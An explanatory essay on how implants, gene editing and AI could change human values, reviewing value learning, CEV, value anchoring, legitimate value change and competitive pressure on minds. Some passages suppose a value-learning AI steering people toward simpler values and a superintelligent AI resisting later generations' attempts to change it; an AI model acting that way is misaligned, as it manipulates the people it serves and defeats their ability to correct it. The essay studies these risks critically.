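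## What a detailed model of human values could decide

A detailed model of human values could help the engineer's husband judge whether she had grown wiser or merely colder. It would describe what people care about and how strongly, why they care, how their values change with age, experience and culture, and when they are mistaken about what they want. It would also need a lot of information about the engineer, because much of what she values comes from her own life.

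In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, proposes evolutionary psychology as the scientific basis for such a model. This field explains behaviour by how it helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce. Some evolved preferences serve a person's own interests, such as wanting all the money in the bank. Others, such as a sense of fairness, help people to live together in large groups. The theory also predicts some of people's mistakes. For example, a craving for sugar did little harm when sugar was scarce, but now contributes to diabetes.

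Dearnaley expects the model to give only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. It would certainly rank human survival above extinction, but it might not settle how much freedom to give up for a more united society. Suppose it ranks outcome A above B but does not rank C against either. Three complete rankings fit (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B), and the model gives no reason to prefer any of them. Since humans did not evolve to choose between brain implants, the model could leave many of the engineer's later options unranked. Dearnaley also admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that its hypotheses are much easier to invent than to test. He expects AI to do most of the remaining research.

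The model could help the engineer in three ways. First, it could identify which of her traits matter for what she cares about. If she cares most about her friendships, it might show that they depend on her noticing when someone is upset and hardly at all on her memory for names. She could then accept an implant that remembers names for her and refuse one that reads faces for her.

A detailed model of human values could also predict how a modification would affect those traits. This is much harder, because abilities and values seem to be entangled in the brain and nobody has yet had implants like hers.

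Finally, the model could serve as a baseline for measuring how much a person's values drift. Before her first operation, the engineer could answer several hundred questions about what she would do in different situations, and divide 100 points among them by how much each matters to her. Her drift is the total points on the questions she later answers differently. If she changes her answers to questions worth 12 points, some of that change may come from learning, as when she discovers that people have been altering her wild rivers for thousands of years. A good model could estimate how she would have answered if she had learned the same facts without the implant. If 9 of the 12 points would have changed anyway, she and her husband need to worry about only 3. This comparison stops working once she learns things she could not have understood without the implant.

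AI can already make a modest version of this prediction. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, which asks about many social and political attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models.

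These results make the baseline questionnaire look feasible. They are much weaker evidence about implants, because both systems used data about ordinary people to predict ordinary people. Survey answers and laboratory choices also differ from decisions about what is worth sacrificing a career or a marriage for.

### From predicting values to deciding by them

Even with a perfect prediction, the engineer would still have to decide whose values should count. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) raises this problem for people with dementia, who may no longer value things that used to be important to them. Carers usually try to respect a person's values, but they have to decide whether to follow the former or the present ones. A model could describe both sets in complete detail without settling which to follow.

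It also wouldn't show that a person's values were good for anyone else. *Uploading*, an earlier essay by Dearnaley, points out that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's. Stalin, for example, had human desires. An upload of a selfish person could pass every test for drift and still be dangerous, especially if it became far more intelligent than everyone around it. The husband already trusted his wife, so he asked only whether she was still herself. A stranger would also want to know whether her values were good for other people.

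In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which gives authority to improved versions of people. An AI would predict what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that converged. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for AI, not a permanent rule. He apparently considered it obsolete soon after publishing it, but no replacement has won wide acceptance.

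Dearnaley complains that nobody knows whether the process would converge, or whether it could converge on several different answers. He also doubts that an AI could carry out the part about maturing together, because it would have to forecast how a culture develops. Small errors in such a forecast probably grow, as they do in weather forecasts. If they doubled every five years (an invented figure), making the starting data a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 50 years. The culture would also contain superintelligent AIs, whose discoveries the forecaster would have to predict.

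The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more basic objection. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. Idealising a machine with a goal written into it would be straightforward, since one could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Human beings have no such goal, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that the idealisation is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. There is therefore no independent fact about a person's true values to check the result against.

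Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. The original Joe would rather have happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Joe would agree with him after going through the same process, but that doesn't show which of these happened.

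People could choose their own method of idealisation, but they may be torn about the method too, and their present choice might be a mistake. Their idealised selves could choose it instead, but a process that brainwashed someone into loving paperclips could also make them approve of the process. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can be useful advisers but have authority only if the person chooses to give it to them.

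He doesn't think this makes idealisation useless. If hardly any of the people he could plausibly become would want to torture cats, that is good evidence that doing it now would be a mistake. The engineer could use a model of her values the same way, to work out how she might judge an implant after many different courses of study, argument and experience. If she rejected it in nearly all of them, she would have a strong reason to refuse. If her verdict depended on which books she had read first, she would still have to decide for herself.

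### An AI that changes what it is trying to measure

Value learning means designing an AI to find out what humans value and to act on its best current estimate. This seems to avoid the need to get everything right in advance. An AI that can't tell whether people want to protect a river for its fish or for its beauty has a reason to ask before building a dam. It accepts correction because a mistake about human values would make it fail by its own standard. Supporters hope that an AI that starts out roughly right will keep improving until its goals match ours.

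Dearnaley favours value learning, but in December 2023 he described a problem with it that implants make much worse.

1. A value-learning AI tries to satisfy whatever values humans have.
2. Those values come partly from genes and partly from upbringing and culture, so they can change.
3. An AI that teaches, advises and entertains people will influence their values, even if it tries not to.
4. It therefore helps to set the target it is aiming at. People may come to want something new, and the AI will count it as a success when they get it.
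5. Culture alone can move values only so far, because each generation starts life with much the same genes.
6. Gene editing and implants can change the inherited part too, which removes almost every limit.
7. Each change may look good to the people who make it, even if the final result would horrify the people who started.

The reasoning that makes Gandhi refuse the pill doesn't protect against this. The AI keeps the same goal, just as someone can replace everything in their wardrobe and still want to wear the latest fashion. It might even prefer people to have simple values that are easy to satisfy.

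Dearnaley illustrates the limits of culture with religious groups that tried to suppress the sex drive. A few succeeded so well that they nearly died out, but most people still had the drive. The limits of technology are much wider. He expects that within a century of superintelligence, and perhaps sooner, engineers could turn a human being into something close to a machine that cares only about making paperclips.

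In February 2026 Dearnaley returned to the problem, which he also calls value mutation, and compared it to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane on its own bonnet. He guessed that value mutation has a roughly 50 per cent chance of leading to the loss of nearly everything people now value. He has stronger evidence that people will change their own drives, since many already pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic, which reduces their hunger. But they take it for health or looks, which they already valued. This shows that people will give up a drive that interferes with their other aims, but not that they will eventually give up those aims too.

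### Sixty acceptable changes

A toy calculation shows how step 7 could happen. Suppose a society changes itself 60 times, and each change keeps 95 per cent of the values people held just before it. The share of the original values left at the end is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or less than 5 per cent. If people approve of any change that keeps at least 90 per cent of their present values, they will approve of all 60. The founders would share less than half of their descendants' values after the 14th.

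The calculation assumes that one can count values and weigh them against each other. It also assumes that every change removes the same proportion of whatever is left, that no value is protected, and that lost values never come back. Changing these assumptions changes the result substantially.

| Assumption | Original values left after 60 changes |
|---|---|
| Each change removes 5 per cent of those remaining | 5 per cent |
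| The same, but 40 per cent of the original values never change | 43 per cent |
| Each change also restores 5 per cent of those already lost | 50 per cent |
| The first change removes 5 per cent, and each later one half as large a share as the last | 90 per cent |

So Dearnaley's result requires a long series of changes that stay about the same size, with nothing to pull values back. He thinks human genes now provide that pull, and he fears that people will edit it away.

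The calculation also treats every change as a loss. A Roman who approved of slavery would share fewer values with people today than with his neighbours, but most of us don't regret that. A low percentage shows that the founders and their descendants disagree, but not who is right. Dearnaley acknowledges that values have changed for centuries, often as a useful response to new circumstances. He wants them to keep changing when there is a good reason, preferably one that earlier people would accept on reflection.

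### Where to anchor the values

An obvious remedy is to tie the AI to some fixed set of human values. Dearnaley considers several, and finds a fault in each.

The AI could follow unmodified human values and take great care not to influence them. This would rule out crude methods such as terror, lies and addiction, which visibly damage people. But there is no neutral way to bring up a child. The most neutral upbringing might be the hunter-gatherer life humans evolved for, but hunter-gatherer cultures differ a great deal. The AI also can't easily work out what people would have valued without it. Even simple chess programs have changed how people feel about chess.

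Another candidate is the values people held just before superintelligence arrived. Historians and AIs would have plenty of evidence about these, including most of the internet. But people in the 2020s have hardly thought about living as uploads or sharing their minds with machines, so their opinions about this would be naive. Relying on their values would also make their prejudices permanent.

An average of human values over time would be less arbitrary than the values of a single moment. But averaging over a recent period only delays the drift. If values move steadily in one direction, a 50-year average trails them by 25 years and moves just as fast. An average over everyone who has ever lived would stay much steadier, but only about one in 14 of those people is alive now, so the views of the dead would dominate, including many that grew out of ignorance. The AI would also have to reconstruct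 the values of prehistoric people, such as those who lived in North America at the end of the last ice age.

Dearnaley's more flexible suggestion is a penalty on distance. In rough symbols, the AI would choose the action with the highest

U − λd,

where U is how much people at the time would value the result, d is how far their values would then be from the founders', and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, this is ordinary value learning. If λ is enormous, nothing can ever change. The penalty has to depend on the distance from the starting point, because merely limiting the size of each step would let values wander just as far, only more slowly.

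Nobody knows how to choose λ, and testing different settings would mean simulating whole future civilisations. The penalty also raises a political problem, because it would not protect the founders' values for long if later generations could remove it. If they couldn't, a superintelligent AI would resist their attempts to change it, giving the founders what Dearnaley calls a "posthumous veto". He sees no rational way to choose between these dangers, and suspects that people's answers mostly reflect how much they like novelty.

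The engineer would face a smaller version of this choice if she had to decide in advance how far her answers could drift from the baseline before her husband switched off the implants.

### Evolved-values learning

Dearnaley tentatively proposes "evolved-values learning", in which an AI would serve the current values of an evolved, intelligent species. When those values didn't favor one action over another, the AI would consult the species' evolved instincts to break the tie. It would ignore values that resulted from gene editing unless the edited people could survive and reproduce at least as well as an evolved species in some natural habitat, using nothing more advanced than Stone Age tools.

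Implants can't pass this test, because nobody can make them with Stone Age tools. Any value that an implant installs therefore has no moral weight, and the AI would go by what the person would have valued without it. Other cyborg changes are allowed as long as the person's values stay compatible with her evolved ones. The engineer could have her arithmetic implant, and even one that drafted her designs. But if a later implant gave her a passion for sorting gravel, the AI would have no reason to help her pursue it.

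Dearnaley gives two reasons for the rule. The first is that people who can live without advanced technology could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. The second is that evolved values reflect what a living creature needs, whereas a designer can give a cyborg any values at all. This second reason is more relevant to the engineer, but it doesn't justify ignoring her completely. If she has loved sorting gravel for 20 years and would be miserable without it, her misery is as real as anyone else's. The man who came to love Johnny Cash during deep brain stimulation presents the same difficulty. The rule discounts values that come from illness, so it could probably respect what treatment restored, but his taste for Cash was new.

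Dearnaley tests the proposal on two imaginary gene-editing programmes. For the first, he supposes that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2 to 4 per cent of people, though he doesn't claim to know this. Parents could have the relevant genes edited in their children, and psychopathy would disappear within a few generations. He expects most people to support this, and thinks he would too, with some squeamishness.

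Psychopaths do well when they are rare and surrounded by trusting people, so if a few reappeared in a population edited to remove them, they would spread. The edited population is therefore not evolutionarily stable, which means that a rare competing type could invade it. Under Dearnaley's rule, this makes the change invalid, and the AI would have to keep giving weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted. To make the change valid, the editors would also have to make everyone else good at spotting psychopaths and shutting them out.

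The other programme aims to end war. People find it easier to kill enemies they no longer see as fully human. If countries edited out the capacity to dehumanise outsiders, any country that kept it could defeat the others. Dearnaley proposes a subtler edit that would let people dehumanise a group only if they had clear evidence that it had dehumanised others first. If everyone had the edit, nothing would normally trigger this response. If an unedited group attacked, the edited people would be only slightly slower to prepare for war. He thinks they would win against unedited tribes even on the savanna, so their more peaceful values would count.

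These cases show a weakness in the rule, which rewards whatever succeeds in Stone Age competition. An edit that made people more ruthless and better at raiding their neighbours could pass, while one that made them kinder to strangers might fail. Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary test gives the opposite answer about kindness, since they accept a compassion drug on the grounds that evolution's aims are not ours. Dearnaley has other criteria that would count against the ruthless edit, including a low risk of human extinction and plenty of the things people instinctively approve of. But then the moral judgement comes from those criteria rather than from evolutionary fitness.

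Commenters on the 2025 essay object that evolution also gave people ambition, a desire to dominate and a preference for their own tribe. One adds that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replies that he means only the values the great majority share, and that the model should give no answer where people disagree.

Genes may also specify too little of what people value for the genome to serve as an anchor. According to a reply in the discussion *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being “hack after evolutionary hack”?*, values are mostly products of learning set in motion by simple signals in the brain, not a large collection of inherited adaptations. If so, an anchor in the genome would preserve those signals but leave much of what people care about free to drift.

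Dearnaley partly returns to CEV when evolved values work badly in modern conditions. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he imagines AIs asking whether to let people eat themselves to death. He thinks that, if there is no easy fix, the AIs should discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more evolved", perhaps only within some limit. This advice is sensible for overeating, but almost every decision about implants lies outside the conditions for which humans evolved. The engineer would therefore usually have to consult an idealised self, and Carlsmith's objection would apply again.

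### Whether a good AI would prevent the drift

Several commenters on the 2026 essay think Dearnaley underestimates a well-aligned AI. One argues that learning new facts should change only instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else. For example, someone who stops despising a group after getting to know its members may have cared about human happiness all along. The commenter argues that a change in terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, is almost always bad by the person's own standards. A superintelligent AI would understand this, according to the commenter, so it would either lock in people's terminal values at once or find a cleverer way to protect them.

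Dearnaley replies that people don't sort their values so neatly. People want to quench their thirst for its own sake, but many would gladly be rid of thirst if they could stay healthy without it. Many Christians have a terminal goal of becoming better Christians, which includes changing what they want. He also expects an aligned AI to respect a society's considered decision to change itself, because the society would want it to.

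The disagreement seems to be about whose values the AI serves. If it serves whoever is alive at the time, greater intelligence makes it better at helping them with the next change. If it protects the founders' values against their descendants' wishes, its designers have already chosen an anchor, and they face the difficulties Dearnaley found with anchors. The commenter can still reply that an AI clever enough to see the problem might find a compromise nobody has thought of. This may be true, but it is hard to rely on a compromise before anyone has seen it.

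Without choosing an anchor, an AI could take the more modest step of showing people where a series of changes is likely to lead. People accept the 60 changes because they judge them one at a time. If the engineer could see a rough forecast of herself after the tenth implant, she could judge the series before accepting the second. A forecast for a single person over a few years might be good enough to use, though forecasts for a whole civilisation would soon become useless.

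Another commenter doubts that values would keep changing. People might revise them only to remove contradictions or to cope with new pressures, and then keep whatever remained. The changes would then get smaller, as in the last row of the table, and most of the original values could survive. Dearnaley answers that cultures also change simply because of fashion. Genes currently pull them back, but a society with a craze for blue cheese could edit its children's genes so that they shared the taste.

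### How a value changed

Nora Ammann, who also writes about AI alignment, focuses more on how values come to change than on how far they move. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of change. A woman who becomes a vegetarian because she has come to care about animals replaces one value with another. A man who values courage and comes to value compassion as well develops a new value. Someone who values honesty refines that value when she decides it rules out misleading people with true statements as well as lying.

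Ammann argues that fixed values would not work for beings like us. People have limited minds and meet situations they have never pictured, so they can't have values about everything in advance and have to form some along the way. Ammann accepts that some values are much harder to change than others. A person who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest in the box when it is empty, but will still like chocolate. Ammann doesn't think this makes the deepest values unchangeable. If Ammann is right, an AI that froze the engineer's values on the day of her first operation would harm her too.

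Ammann separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones by comparing three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert its members. Finley watches whatever videos a recommendation algorithm offers and gradually becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same harmless taste, but Daniel's change seems legitimate, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's falls somewhere in between. Ammann thinks the main difference is how much each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

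This criterion gives the engineer better guidance than a percentage does. An implant that helps her follow difficult music, and that she can switch off whenever she likes, leaves her in much the same position as Daniel. If it rewards her for listening whether or not she wants to, she is closer to Elsa. The hard case is an implant that she can switch off but that removes her wish to do so. In one sense she could stop at any time, but few people would call her free to do so. Ammann describes the criterion as a starting point, not a complete account.

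Ammann's view also leads to a different conclusion about Dearnaley's plan to end war. His genetic edit could count as valid because the people who had it would compete successfully. Ammann says her view would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless each person had some way to back out. A child whose parents had edited her genes could not back out, however stable the resulting society was.

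A commenter objects that some good changes can't safely stop halfway, and compares them to crossing a hanging bridge, where standing still is dangerous. Ammann is sympathetic to this objection, and admits that her criterion will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse. Her position implies a duty for AI developers. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes this duty as ensuring that AI neither causes illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevents legitimate ones.

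### Whether evolution discredits values

A model that explains why people have their values might also give them reason to doubt those values. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped what people value by favouring whatever spread their genes, and that if it did so regardless of what is really good, people have no reason to trust their values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) compares this to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by luck, but you would no longer be justified in holding it.

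The philosopher Sharon Street presents the argument as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that some things are good whatever people think of them. If evolution had no connection with these truths, it could have led people to them only by an astonishing coincidence. If it did have a connection, that must be because grasping the truths helped our ancestors survive, a claim Street considers poor science. Street concludes that what is good depends on people's attitudes, so there are no independent truths about value that evolution could have led people away from.

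Dearnaley gives values weight because they evolved, which the debunkers treat as a reason to doubt them. He avoids a direct clash by saying that he only describes what humans value and makes no claim about moral truth. The debunkers' argument therefore doesn't undermine his description, but this position leaves him without a moral argument for putting evolved values ahead of those an implant installs, unless he appeals to what people already want.

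According to Dale and Saad, an AI that follows human preferences can't ignore debunking arguments either. People may want their values to reflect the best evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. An AI working out what they would want on reflection would then have to consider how they would react to that evidence. Suppose the engineer learned from a model that her special concern for family and friends evolved because it helped her ancestors' genes to spread. She might be unmoved, as most people are, or she might begin to think the concern arbitrary. An idealised self that thought it arbitrary would not reliably protect her marriage.

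Dale and Saad don't claim that the debunking arguments succeed. They recommend that AI err on the side of changing its values too little in response to them, and that people be able to correct it. People can usually correct an AI later if it wrongly refused to change, but if a powerful AI wrongly stopped caring about human life, there might be nobody left to correct it.

They also suggest giving decisions to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of a language model represent a utilitarian, who judges actions by their total benefits, a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and a defender of common sense. The copies are given invented evidence that people evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons that discredit the belief. They then vote on whether to kill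 someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote has to be unanimous, one member with better judgement can save the person by voting against the killing.

The engineer could use several models of her values in this way, each built on different assumptions, and refuse any irreversible implant that at least one of them flagged as harmful. Suppose each of three models misses 20 per cent of harmful implants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent. But if each model also wrongly flags 20 per cent of good implants, she will reject about half of the good ones. If the models share training data, their mistakes will probably not be independent, and all three will miss more harmful implants than this calculation predicts.

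Dale and Saad warn that such a parliament is suitable only where waiting is safer than acting, unlike in combat or motorway driving. The engineer's decision about an implant seems able to wait, but that may change once competitors have implants.

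## Whether competition would take the choice away

If the engineer's rivals can design a bridge in an afternoon, she can keep refusing implants only as long as she can afford to lose the work. Some writers think this sort of pressure will decide the matter for everyone. They argue that minds that drop their human traits will produce more and multiply faster than minds that keep them, and so will eventually dominate, whatever most people want.

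In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2012) uses a 1960s experiment as his model. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA, the molecule that carried its genes, in a dish with the raw materials for copying it. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and repeated the process. Sotala reports that after 74 rounds the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases (the units of the genetic code) to 220. The RNA no longer had to build the virus's protein coat, so the genes for such jobs only slowed copying, and strands that had lost them took over.

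Sotala thinks constraints of various kinds keep human beings human, and lists six that technology could remove, roughly from the least to the most serious:

- People don't know the best way to satisfy all their desires, and lack the willpower to follow it. Someone who had both might never again feel that she was choosing freely.
- Minds are separate. Directly connected brains might merge until there were no distinct persons.
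- People can't rewrite their desires. If they could, they might make themselves slightly happier, then slightly happier again, until they did nothing but enjoy it.
- Nobody can build a superintelligence. Once people can, AIs that ignore human life and property might defeat AIs that protect them.
- People have to do their own thinking, and can't hand all of it to unconscious programs.
- Nobody can copy the best workers. If minds ran on computers, the ones that earned enough to pay for more hardware would multiply, and those might be the ones that never stopped working.

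He says a person who escaped one of these constraints might still be recognisable, but one who escaped enough of them would not be. Anyone who chose to keep the constraints would have to live with people who had escaped them, and those people might end up ruling the world.

### What the RNA experiment assumed

The original report, *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967), describes a smaller loss. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, which left over 700 bases. A later review, *Viruses and Evolution*, gives figures close to Sotala's, but they probably describe an even shorter molecule that Spiegelman's laboratory studied afterwards. Even with the smaller loss reported in 1967, new copies appeared about 15 times as fast, because the shortened RNA grew 2.6 times as fast by weight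 and each copy needed only 17 per cent as much material (2.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 15).

The experiment's conditions matter more to the argument than the exact length. The researchers supplied the enzyme that copies the RNA, so a strand lost nothing by dropping the gene for it. They also selected for speed alone, cutting the time between transfers from 20 minutes to 5 so that only strands copied quickly reached the next tube.

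Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, changed the first of these conditions by using RNA that had to carry the instructions for its own copying enzyme. They kept it in tiny droplets of water in oil, which they regularly diluted and mixed, for 240 rounds of five hours. Shortened strands without the gene appeared and were copied by enzymes that other strands produced, but these parasites never took over. Near the end, three lineages that made the enzyme and two parasitic ones were coexisting fairly stably, and the enzyme from one lineage could copy all the others. Two further runs also produced several coexisting lineages. The droplets helped, because a parasite alone in a droplet has nothing to copy it. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* explains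 that "survival of the shortest" occurs unless some kind of selection favours the strands that do useful work.

So the RNA shrank because something else did the work of the missing genes, and because only speed mattered. The first condition could easily hold for people. Advanced AI might do their thinking for them, much as the researchers supplied the enzyme, and a mind that stopped thinking for itself would then lose nothing. The second is more doubtful. People choose colleagues, partners and leaders for many reasons besides output, and unlike RNA, they can see what is happening and make rules about it.

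One kind of mind also displaces another faster when its advantage is larger. Suppose 1 per cent of minds have shed their human traits, and this group grows faster than the rest. For it to reach 99 per cent of the total, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's has to rise 9,801-fold. That takes about 920 years if its advantage is 1 per cent a year, and 96 years if it is 10 per cent. If minds can copy themselves and this group manages one extra doubling a month, it takes a little over 13 months. That would leave little time to respond, which may be why Sotala puts copying at the end of his list.

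The other minds could double their population while this happens and still become a tiny minority, just as the brain becomes a tiny part of de Garis's hybrid. Being outnumbered would be harmless if the majority left them alone, so the argument also requires a reason to think the majority would interfere.

One reader on the forum LessWrong asked what was wrong with human beings gradually turning into something better adapted. Sotala replied that he wouldn't particularly mind people growing artificial extensions to their brains, since this would leave most of the constraints in place. He feared replicators that cared only about making copies and might not be conscious. The first reader answered that an alien might describe humanity the same way. Another reader pointed out that the alien would be wrong, since birth rates fall in wealthy countries and people evidently care about other things.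 This is good evidence that competition has not yet turned people into mere replicators, but weak evidence about the future, because natural selection among humans is slow and selection among copied minds might be fast.

Some readers thought an extremely efficient mind, trimmed to suit one set of conditions, would die out when those conditions changed, so an intelligent successor would keep some variety. That is plausible, but that variety need not include anything human. A more hopeful reader expected people to specialise in feeling, since the machines would exist to make humans happy, and to keep choosing capable and attractive partners. This might preserve human traits for as long as people need partners to reproduce, but it offers no protection against minds that multiply by copying.

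### Minds with nobody inside

Sotala takes the last two constraints from Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which argues against the assumption that evolution tends towards things we value. Bostrom imagines a society of uploads in which companies sell standard mental modules. A person rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine her goals and manage her life. Each module does its job better than she could, so people who use them earn more and can afford more copies of themselves, while those who insist on doing their own thinking fall behind.

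It is possible that no module is conscious and that the modules work best when connected in ways that don't produce consciousness either. The result would be a rich and technically advanced civilisation that nobody experiences, which Bostrom later compared to Disneyland without children.

In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lead miserable lives. Humour, music and dancing may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake signals of health and intelligence to possible partners and allies. If an auditor could instead inspect minds' code and certify their quality, they would no longer need such signals. The minds that survived might be those content to work without pause on some dull task.

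Both scenarios are possible, but the first depends on an unsolved question about consciousness. If flexible, general intelligence requires consciousness, competition would preserve it because it is useful. But if consciousness comes from a feature of brains that intelligence doesn't need, competition could remove it without anybody noticing, since the modules would still produce reports of feelings. The engineer's later implants resemble Bostrom's modules quite closely, particularly the one that advises her on which ambitions to keep. She remains conscious even if the implants aren't, because she keeps her brain. The danger is that keeping it will put her at a disadvantage against competitors who have learned to do without one.

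### Ten bits per second

Elon Musk thinks a faster connection between brains and computers would keep people relevant. He has said that Neuralink's purpose is to make humans "symbiotic with AI" and that the obstacle is bandwidth, because fingers are too slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) call this "the Musk illusion" and argue that fingers are about as fast as the thinking behind them.

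They measure how much a person's behaviour can settle in a second. An expert typist manages about 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. The rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

To check whether hand movement limits how fast people process information, researchers looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player first studies the cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so someone who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second while barely using their hands. Solving the cube then takes roughly as long as studying it, which suggests that movement was not holding the player back.

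The rates for other activities are about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude. The senses gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however many electrodes he had, and that he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get round this limit.

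Critics mostly object to applying the figure to the whole nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could run much faster. He and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system, an objection that *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports in a survey of human information rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a figure. If 14 groups of joints can each take one of 10 positions, and the brain updates them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes

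14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This overstates the information, because a moving arm's next position is largely predictable from its last one. The critics are probably still right that the body carries more information than the conscious mind. That helps someone control a robotic arm gracefully, but it does little to help an engineer decide whether a bridge should have two towers or three.

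A more serious gap is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary senses and muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts that the head could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, whose size has not yet been measured, but still expects diminishing returns. An implant can pick up a word that someone is preparing to say, but the word may be one of several candidates, or one they are trying to suppress. They have to select it and stand by it before it counts as something they said, and that takes time. Extra electrodes speed up reading a decision far more than making it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts and concepts straight into a brain, which would help people take in more even if they decided no faster.

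Ten bits per second is enough to choose among about a thousand options every second, so a slow brain could in principle steer a very fast machine. The trouble is the waiting. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how far one slow stage limits a whole process. If a fraction *h* of the work has to go through a person, and a machine does the rest *k* times faster than before, the overall speed-up is

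1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Suppose a design takes an engineer 100 hours, 10 of which she spends making judgements. With a machine that does everything else 1,000 times faster, the project takes just over 10 hours. A competitor whose machine makes the judgements too, at the same speed, needs 6 minutes. The engineer can narrow the gap by cutting her judgement to one hour, and then to a minute, but each cut gives the machine more of the decisions. She also has to understand a design before she can judge it, and with less time to do so, she will rely more on the machine's summary of its own work.

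An early reply to Musk in The Conversation anticipated this. It suggested that people might at first be useful for subtle judgements that software gets wrong, but that there would be less reason to include them as the software improved. Zheng and Meister expect the same on the roads, which were designed for people, who process 10 bits per second. They suggest that once people stop driving, the roads could be rebuilt for much faster machines, and that people should then avoid them just as snails should avoid motorways.

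These limits apply to people who keep their brains as they are and add machinery, which seemed the gentlest way to become a cyborg, but not to people whose brains have been rebuilt to run faster. If the engineer wants to win, competition pushes her to change or bypass her brain, which carries the greatest risks to her survival and values.

### When a person still improves the result

A slow partner can be worth waiting for if they improve the work. Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who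 included grandmasters also using computers, because the amateurs were better at managing the programs. That skill lost its value as the programs improved, and in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game is now a draw.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern by combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each comparing people, an AI system and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In an experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another,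 on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People did better with AI on tasks such as writing than on tasks that required a decision, though few of the experiments tested this.

These systems are now old, but the reason for the losses still applies. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and a person can overrule it. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person improves the result only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The standard she has to meet rises as the AI improves, even if her ability doesn't change.

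Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found much the same in medicine. They gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who used their normal resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent.

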